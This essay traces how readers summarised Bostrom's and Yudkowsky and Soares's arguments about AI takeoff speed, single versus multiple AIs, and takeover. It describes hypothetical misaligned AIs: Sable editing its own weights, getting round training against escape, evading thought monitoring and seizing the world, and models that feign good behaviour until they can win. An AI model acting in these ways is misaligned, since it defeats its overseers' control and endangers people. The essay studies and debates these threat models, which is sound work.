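People could narrow the argument further by choosing which passages to quote. The blogger Jason Kottke recommended the essays in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015) and reproduced a passage about a single AI that starts at the level of a "village idiot", improves itself until it equals Einstein, and then makes ever larger leaps. That is very close to the idea of a single self-improving mind that Evans and colleagues attacked eleven years later.

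In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), the career advice charity 80,000 Hours announced a new profile of the problem and summarised the case in a few sentences. It said that many experts saw a significant chance of superintelligent machines within the century, that the dangers were "catastrophic accidents or misuse", and that total funding for work on them was well below $10 million a year. The summary mentions neither the speed of the takeoff nor the number of AIs. Wiblin opened the profile itself by comparing the change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which spread through whole societies over generations. That comparison is closer to Hanson's picture of shared growth than to one AI taking over within days.

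In *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander (2016) kept Bostrom's three speeds of takeoff (slow, moderate and fast) and argued for the moderate kind as well as the fast. Under the heading *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, he used the history of the board game Go. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander added fifty years to each date and applied the pattern to intelligence in general, so that machines would still be less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

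His argument for a fast takeoff, under *Why might we expect a fast takeoff?*, starts with an AI as clever as Einstein. If its owners moved it to TaihuLight, the top supercomputer of 2016, it would work two hundred times faster and make a revolutionary discovery every week. The top computer of 2026 might be another hundred times faster, which would mean a discovery every few hours. But that second speedup takes ten years of hardware progress. Only the move to TaihuLight could happen within days, and only if somebody had already built an artificial Einstein on a much smaller computer. Bostrom's argument from spare hardware has the same weakness.

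Alexander also started the takeoff earlier than Bostrom, who measured it from the point when a machine reaches human level. In Alexander's fast takeoff, computers go "from infrahuman to human to superhuman in only days or weeks". Anyone who learned the term from him would think that a fast takeoff includes the sudden arrival of human-level AI, whereas Bostrom's definition leaves open how suddenly it arrives. This may be one way that the claim Garfinkel criticised became attached to the term, although nobody has traced it to the FAQ.

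### A scenario named after the book

By 2020, specialists were using the book's title as the name of a scenario. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at organisations such as MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among five scenarios and a category for anything else.

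Clarke and colleagues called one of the five scenarios "Superintelligence". In it, "a single AI system with goals that are hostile to humanity" quickly becomes capable of complete world domination and leaves a future with very little of what people value. They added that the book described this scenario.

Their wording therefore specifies one AI and a rapid rise, though "quickly" could mean a week or a year. It also describes the AI as hostile, which Bostrom's argument doesn't require, since his paperclip maker isn't hostile to people.

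The description is good evidence of how people had come to use Bostrom's title, but poor evidence of what he wrote. Clarke and colleagues chose the book's name as a label that other specialists would recognise. In a footnote, they acknowledged that Bostrom describes many scenarios. They thought this was the one most people remembered, and that naming it after the book had probably been a mistake. This was only their impression, since they hadn't asked anyone what the book said, but they worked among its readers and knew that it was broader than their description.

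The respondents didn't treat the scenario as the obvious way for things to go wrong. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for the "other" category it was 20 percent. The alternatives to "Superintelligence" were:

- many AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence, and that fail catastrophically once they are capable enough
- AIs that pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about
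- a war that developments in AI make worse
- deliberate misuse

Respondents had to assume that an AI catastrophe would occur when they gave these figures. Someone who thought such a catastrophe 10 percent likely and gave "Superintelligence" 10 percent therefore thought the scenario 1 percent likely overall. A quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5 percent or less, a quarter gave it 20 percent or more, and at least one gave it 70 percent or more.

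About 69 percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for this scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned against reading too much into that, because the shares have to add up to 100 percent. A researcher who became more worried about war would have to lower some other estimate, even if a fast takeoff seemed as plausible as ever. A researcher could also associate the scenario with Bostrom's book and still give it only a tenth of the probability.

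Alexander discussed the results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He called "Superintelligence" the "classic" scenario that had started the field, and credited it to people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But he changed the single AI to "one (or a few)" and made its arrival "completely unexpected". As one possible reason for a rapid rise, he suggested that if $10,000 of computing power bought an AI with an IQ of 100, then $50,000 might buy one with an IQ of 500. Good had made a similar guess in 1965.

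### "The Bostrom arguments"

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, had made a related claim the year before. He said in an interview, *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". He was explaining why he had cut his estimate of existential risk this century from 20 percent to 1 percent. He had arrived at the higher figure mainly by deferring to a colleague. When he looked at the arguments himself, he found that people now gave different reasons for the same worry and that nobody had published the new reasons in depth.

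MacAskill described a "Bostrom-Yudkowsky scenario" in which AI "moves very quickly to superintelligence", after which its values, or those of whoever controls it, determine everything that follows, though he didn't want to claim that either man thought this very likely. He contrasted it with the view of Christiano, who didn't expect "a sudden explosion in a single AI system". He also described a "classic Bostrom paradigm" in which a hugely powerful agent takes somebody's command literally. He said developers now instead start with a weak system and gradually make it smarter while watching how it behaves.

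The "paradigm" leaves out Bostrom's story about trucks and drones (p. 117), in which people do watch AI improve gradually and draw the wrong lesson.

The remark is weak evidence of what researchers believed, since MacAskill said that opinion was split and that he had "no conception" of how common each view was. Sammy Martin replied that researchers had mostly become less confident about a jump before human level, but still expected very fast progress after it. The remark is stronger evidence of what people attributed to Bostrom, because MacAskill had attended the seminars for the book in 2012 and 2013, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2025, rather than learning about it from a summary. By 2025 he had also come to take the idea of an intelligence explosion much more seriously.

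The most detailed account of how the arguments had changed is Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), which he wrote while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, then directed by Bostrom. Adamczewski held that *Superintelligence* combines a focus on the problem of giving AI the right goals, an assumption that AI will probably become superintelligent through a discontinuous jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. In his view, Bostrom needed the jump to show that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people couldn't fix an AI's goals by trial and error, and that an AI would probably behave well until it was strong enough to act against people.

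According to Adamczewski, later arguments did not rely on all three. Christiano and Grace did not assume a jump but still worried that AIs would have the wrong goals. They thought human values could gradually lose influence if people deployed AIs throughout the economy before solving that problem. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value, none of which depends on an AI having the wrong goals.

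Adamczewski was too quick to say that a decisive advantage requires a jump. In Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart, accelerating growth is enough for the leader to win. Adamczewski's other two points are more persuasive because, as Garfinkel said, gradual progress would let people catch early failures. Bostrom's only argument against this was the story about trucks and drones.

Readers disputed how much the arguments had changed. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* believed that many people who worry about a jump think it less than 50 percent likely, but likely enough to prepare for. Such people reason about what would follow from a jump without assuming that one will happen. Another commenter suggested that some people already worried about misuse in 2010, and that the community had since widened to include them. If so, the typical argument could change without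 anybody changing their mind. In a further comment, a reader questioned the division into early and recent arguments. The reader argued that one early worry, whether an AI would keep its values while it modified itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth, whereas the supposedly recent worry about arms races depends on people expecting it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had noticed the same variety a few months before Adamczewski. He wrote in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) that at a conference that January he had found at least six distinct arguments where he had previously seen different sides of one idea. In the discussion that followed, he offered three explanations for the changes he thought he had seen, though he doubted that any one of them explained everything. Newcomers might have disagreed with the original arguments and made new ones, some of the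 original proponents might have changed their minds, or people might have misread the proponents, who had stressed some of their beliefs more than others.

A participant in the early debates objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old. This person recalled that the early interest in creating a singleton came only partly from expecting a local intelligence explosion, and that some people wanted one because they feared competition among many AIs would end badly whatever anyone did. If that recollection is right, an early text that focuses on one dominant power may express a preference as well as a prediction.

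### Separating the causes

The narrow reading could have come from people who simplified the book, from the book's own emphasis, or from Yudkowsky. A survey could help separate these by asking people who had read *Superintelligence*, and people who had only read about it, how long Bostrom expected a takeoff to last and how many powers he expected to survive it. If both groups answered "days" and "one", the more likely cause would be the book's emphasis or Yudkowsky's influence. If only the second group did, it would be simplified introductions. Without such a survey, the best evidence is how particular people described the position, and their descriptions differed.

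| Description | Speed | Number of AIs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own conclusions | Probably minutes to years, possibly decades or longer | One power or several, depending largely on speed | Almost any |
| MacAskill, in Wiblin and Harris | "Very quickly" | One | Its own or its controllers' |
| Clarke and colleagues | "Quickly" | One | Hostile to humanity |
| Astral Codex Ten | "Very quickly" | "One (or a few)" | Untested |

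Some popularisers simplified the book. Urban reduced three forms of superintelligence to two, and Kottke picked out the passage about one self-improving machine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some researchers didn't depend on a blog post for their knowledge of the book. MacAskill had attended the seminars, Adamczewski worked at Bostrom's institute, and Clarke and colleagues knew that the book contained other scenarios.

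For these readers, the book's emphasis is the better explanation. Bostrom said in the preface that he would study an agent with a decisive advantage, and he built his central argument for catastrophe around one. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the book's purpose as explaining how "an all-powerful, superintelligent AI agent might emerge", behave and threaten humanity. That is close to Bostrom's own account of his purpose. Readers would be mistaken only if they inferred from it that he thought nothing else could happen.

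The texts' emphasis better explains why readers remember a single AI than why they remember a fast takeoff. Bostrom's conclusions do not favour a takeoff of days over one of two years, so a reader who remembers only days either focused on his most vivid passages or got the number from somewhere else. The obvious source is Yudkowsky, who forecast weeks or hours.

Later writers often name Bostrom and Yudkowsky together, as MacAskill and Alexander did. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists Bostrom's book and a 2008 work by Yudkowsky among the conventional accounts in which AI systems "rapidly seize control". *Superintelligence* contains such a scenario, but of the two authors only Yudkowsky predicted a takeoff of weeks, a difference that a joint citation obscures. People can also combine separate claims without misreading any particular author. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance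 Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, complains that debates about fast takeoff often treat the resulting catastrophe as "a single mechanism", and divides it into six conditions, only the first of which is that a superintelligent agent exists.

Hanson, an old opponent of Yudkowsky's, may be the clearest case of someone who read Yudkowsky's views into Bostrom's book. In his 2014 review, he described a takeover within a few weeks. That fits Yudkowsky's views better than Bostrom's, though Hanson could have taken it from Bostrom's fastest scenarios.

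Other readers distinguished between the two. *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the online forum LessWrong's wiki, names Bostrom among several people who had discussed a hard takeoff, but credits Yudkowsky with the arguments from unused resources and from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, a section on whether a soft takeoff is more likely comes shortly before the heading "Reply to Bostrom's arguments for a hard takeoff". That heading omits the medium takeoff, but it refers to Bostrom's arguments rather than to an assumption.

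## The same dispute over If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and reviewers soon argued about takeoff again. Clara Collier reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk* in *More Was Possible* (2025) and found its case very hard to believe without "some radical discontinuity" in AI progress. Will MacAskill made a similar complaint on X. Max Harms and Rob Bensinger, colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, replied that the book's argument requires neither a fast takeoff nor a single AI. Harms answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), and Bensinger answered MacAskill in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

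### The argument in steps

Harms checked Collier's charge against a summary of the book by another reviewer, Peter Wildeford. The left column gives a shortened version of that summary, and the other two show where the speed of progress or the number of AIs could matter.

| Step | Does it need a rapid or sudden gain? | Does it need a single AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will eventually build AI that outdoes them at everything. | No | No |
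| 2. Developers grow AIs through training and can't specify or control their values. | No, though developers might learn how if they had longer | No |
| 3. An AI trained to be capable develops goals of its own, which won't match human values. | No | No |
| 4. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to seek power and remove threats, including people. | No | No, though rivals might restrain it |
| 5. People get only one chance to give a superintelligence the right values. | Disputed | Disputed |
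| 6. So building one will almost certainly lead to human extinction. | Only if step 5 does | Only if step 5 does, or if rivals would protect people |
| 7. So governments should halt the development of more powerful AI everywhere. | As for step 6 | As for step 6 |

Harms thought the first four steps, which fill the book's first five chapters, didn't depend on takeoff speed, and he correctly guessed that Collier's real objection was to the fifth step. Collier's review quotes the book's line "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and argues that continuous progress, even if fairly fast, would give people more than one shot.

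Bostrom started his case for catastrophe from the possibility that the first superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Wildeford's summary doesn't include that premise. It instead includes the claim that humanity gets only one chance, which Bostrom also made in his preface.

Collier complained that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences, in the introduction, and doesn't defend it. She considered this a missing premise. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the book argues only about what would happen if an intelligence explosion did occur. This reply is odd, because he had just denied that the book depends on one. The condition in the title is that somebody builds superintelligence, however long it takes.

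### Sable's night

In chapters 7 to 9, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story that Penguin, the book's British publisher, advertises as "one possible extinction scenario". A company called Galvanic leaves its AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. "A new sort of mind begins to think," they write. Sable works out that it wants new skills, that it can gain them by changing its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and that it can get round its training not to escape. Within months it has taken over the world.

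In the book's story, an intelligence explosion happens only after people have lost control. Harms says this was deliberate, to show that the book's argument didn't require one. Bensinger calls the story a soft takeoff, in which AI gets stuck at around the human level.

Collier still saw a jump in the book's scenario, writing in a comment on Harms's post that Sable wakes up overnight with a completely new ability and desire to escape. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that earlier models in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had made the three technical advances behind Sable's new abilities. The commenter compared these advances with the changes between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, such as access to tools and training on long chains of reasoning. Bensinger added that the sixteen-hour run was based on OpenAI's o3, which had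 recently been tested on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and that the field regularly advances by steps of that size.

Another commenter thought Collier had a point about page 123, where Sable's thoughts turn into something like a different language. Galvanic's monitoring tools stop working just as Sable becomes more capable. But the commenter also gave an example of how monitoring could fail without any gain in ability. If an earnest model became sarcastic, a humourless overseer reading its thoughts might not notice that the words now meant something else.

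Collier was right that the story contains a sudden gain, though a moderate one. That doesn't mean steps 1 to 7 need it, since Yudkowsky and Soares could have told the sarcastic version. But they again chose an illustration with a jump in it, and Garfinkel had been uneasy about the older texts for the same reason.

### What Collier and MacAskill said the book needs

Collier changed her criticism over time. In the version of her review that Harms quotes, she called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". She later agreed that this was too extreme. In the published review she refers instead to fast takeoff, in which AI goes rapidly and sharply from below human level to above it on most or all intellectual tasks. In her comment to Harms she defended a narrower claim, that the book's argument requires a radical discontinuity between the first human-level AI and the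 systems before it.

Her first version was about an explosive aftermath, and her last is closer to sudden emergence. Harms's point that Sable doesn't improve itself explosively therefore answers the first but barely addresses the last. For a good part of the exchange, the two sides were discussing different claims that are both called fast takeoff.

In the passages of his review that Bensinger quotes, MacAskill objected that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argued that people would align a system slightly below human level, then use it to help align the next one, and so on, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence unaided. He knew that Yudkowsky saw little or no value in a gradual ramp-up, and thought this view misguided.

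In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill guessed that once AI fully automated AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one year, and he gave a much larger explosion a probability of 10 to 20 percent. His hope allowed for fast progress, but it depended on each new system being close enough to the last for the help to work.

### One chance without a jump

Bensinger answered with an analogy about a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but one day it is big enough for a coup. Testing the general while he can't win doesn't reliably show what he will do once he can. In the book's tenth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when an AI can't win "Before" and the period when it can "After".

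Harms gave the example of an asteroid that astronomers detect late. People know a good deal about spacecraft, which helps, but they still get only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose an imaginary laboratory, Harrow, has a model with a tenth of the ability it would need to overpower humanity, and releases a new one every month that is 5 percent more capable. The month-47 model has 99 percent of the ability it needs, and the month-48 model has 104 percent. Capability grew by the same 5 percent as in every other month. But if the month-48 model has the wrong goals and acts on them successfully, nobody can release a corrected version in month 49.

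By Bensinger's reasoning, 47 months of good behavior would be weaker evidence than Harrow hopes, because a model that wanted power but couldn't take it would have reason to behave well. Even if Harrow can read its models' thoughts, catches one considering whether a coup would succeed yet, and trains it to stop, that training still has to hold in month 48, when a coup would succeed for the first time. Harms added that a model too weak to win might not scheme at all, so the first dangerous model could also be the first to put much effort into scheming, though he was unsure whether this would happen.

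MacAskill would answer that Harrow can use the month-47 model, which is almost as clever, to search for flaws in the month-48 model. Bensinger expected little from such helpers. He thought they would be as stumped as people are, or confidently wrong, or visibly getting nowhere, or clever enough to see that helping wasn't in their interest. He offered this forecast as his basic guess. If he is wrong, 47 months of AI help could make the one attempt much easier.

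Collier disputed the idea that a takeover requires a fixed level of ability. She wrote that taking over the world depends on what people and their other AIs do as well as on how clever the machine is. She also doubted that cleverness could replace slow laboratory work, such as the experiments needed to engineer a virus. In the Harrow example, suppose each month's model also helps people strengthen their defences. If the ability needed for a takeover rises by 3 percent a month, Harrow's models reach it after ten years instead of four, and if it rises by 5 percent a month, they never reach it.

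The example also assumes that models wait until they can win. The month-40 model has 70 percent of the ability it needs, and it can expect Harrow to replace it within weeks with a model that may have different goals. It might therefore try to seize power despite poor odds, and fail publicly. Bensinger cited the danger that new AIs pose to old ones as a reason why even a cautious AI might seize power, but it is equally a reason to expect some AIs to try too early.

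Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect much help from such failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", and that a disaster people could learn from would almost necessarily come from "a much dumber AI". Saying "much" assumes a large gap in capability between the AIs that fail and the AIs that win. If capability grew in steps of 5 percent, the last AI to fail might be nearly as capable as the first to win.

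They also have an answer that doesn't depend on the gap. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they argue that warnings don't help people who don't know how to respond to them, and that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to the warnings they already have. Their example is OceanGate, whose tourist submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the *Titanic* in 2023.

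A commenter on Harms's post denied that there would be any month 48. The commenter compared AI to genetically enhanced people, who might gradually rise to the top of companies and governments and accumulate most of the wealth. They would end up in control, but no single birth would have been decisive. Likewise, developers could release imperfect AIs, watch them fail and correct the next version. Someone replied that the point of no return might come long before any takeover, with no clear sign that it had passed. Critch's stories about automated companies end this way. Their endings are as grim as Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, but involve no single critical attempt.

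The claim that humanity gets only one chance, then, requires only that some AI, or group of AIs, becomes able to overpower humanity and keep control, whether suddenly or gradually. Gradual progress does affect whether people would waste that chance, because it affects how much they know by then and how strong their defences are.

### If progress is slow

Bensinger mostly gave reasons to doubt that progress will be slower. He argued that trends in computing usually hold for a few years before something replaces them, and that a smooth rise in test scores needn't produce a smooth rise in practical power. He also recalled that even Christiano, who did most to popularise the gradual view, said in 2022 that he might raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff to 50 percent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he later lost.

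These points make a jump more likely, so they can't show that the argument works without one. To show that it does, Bensinger relied on the example of the general and on his low opinion of the field. He wrote that more time would help only as much as having ten years instead of one would help an alchemist turn lead into gold. He compared a soft takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one.

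The alchemist has no chance in either case, so the comparison assumes that researchers are nowhere near a solution. Bensinger supported this by arguing that developers patch one bad behaviour at a time without understanding its cause, and that a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when the user switches to Portuguese. But someone who thinks researchers are more like early chemists will expect the extra nine years to matter a great deal.

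### If there are many AIs

"It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough," Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book. They say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the day when they could win. In their online supplement, as Harms quotes it, they call it "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge. Harms thought several AIs could take off in parallel even if the takeoff was very fast, as they do in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. Zvi thought several AIs of similar power would make things worse, because the race between them would leave less room for error and less effort for safety.

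Unlike Sable, the thousands of waiting AIs need a reason to act together. Any one of them might do better by warning people about the others. Bostrom described this difficulty for human conspirators and thought a unified agent would escape it. Collier asked why even the copies of Sable should stay perfectly aligned with one another throughout the takeover. Copies of one model may well share a goal, but that is harder to assume of rival companies' models, and the sentence about thousands of AIs doesn't settle whether they would. The book doesn't assume a single AI, but its argument depends on the AIs not protecting people from one another.

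### Old positions and a new gap

According to Collier, the book's policy proposals rest partly on the beliefs that there will be a single superintelligence and that an AI able to improve its own code would hardly depend on how much hardware it had. The book calls for a ban on owning more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Harms had never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously say that hardware would be irrelevant, and it would be strange to monitor chips if it were. Such a low limit makes sense if better methods will one day let people build dangerous AI with far fewer chips, and those methods could arrive gradually.

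Collier's criticism of Yudkowsky's record was stronger. He once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and she pointed out that it had already spent plenty of time there. Jeffrey Ladish defended the book in a reply to Collier that Zvi reprints, but he agreed that this prediction had turned out quite wrong, and that people might therefore get useful safety research from AIs that weren't yet strongly superhuman. Zvi thought the gap would probably still last only years, not decades. The failed prediction counts against Yudkowsky's judgement about speed, but it isn't a step in the book's argument.

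The position the critics attacked came from Yudkowsky's own views. Harms says that Yudkowsky still thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, and that his default guess is that a very rapid takeoff would let the first AI seize everything. Collier and MacAskill had read him for years, and they attributed these beliefs to a book that was written not to depend on them.

MacAskill and Buck Shlegeris both faulted the book itself for how confidently it states its conclusion. Bensinger insisted that present safety research is insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure it is insufficient, given help from AI and perhaps extra time, and said he still saw no case for that claim. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, but he complained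 that the authors often drop the qualification about techniques and that the title leaves it out.

A large jump in capability would fill this gap, because it would make most earlier lessons useless at once. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the lessons from years of gradual progress would almost certainly fall short, and the example of the general and his soldiers shows only that they might. Collier told Harms that she would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but not that it is a certainty. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove a certainty, and said he would be somewhat skeptical of any reader whom it made as confident as Yudkowsky.
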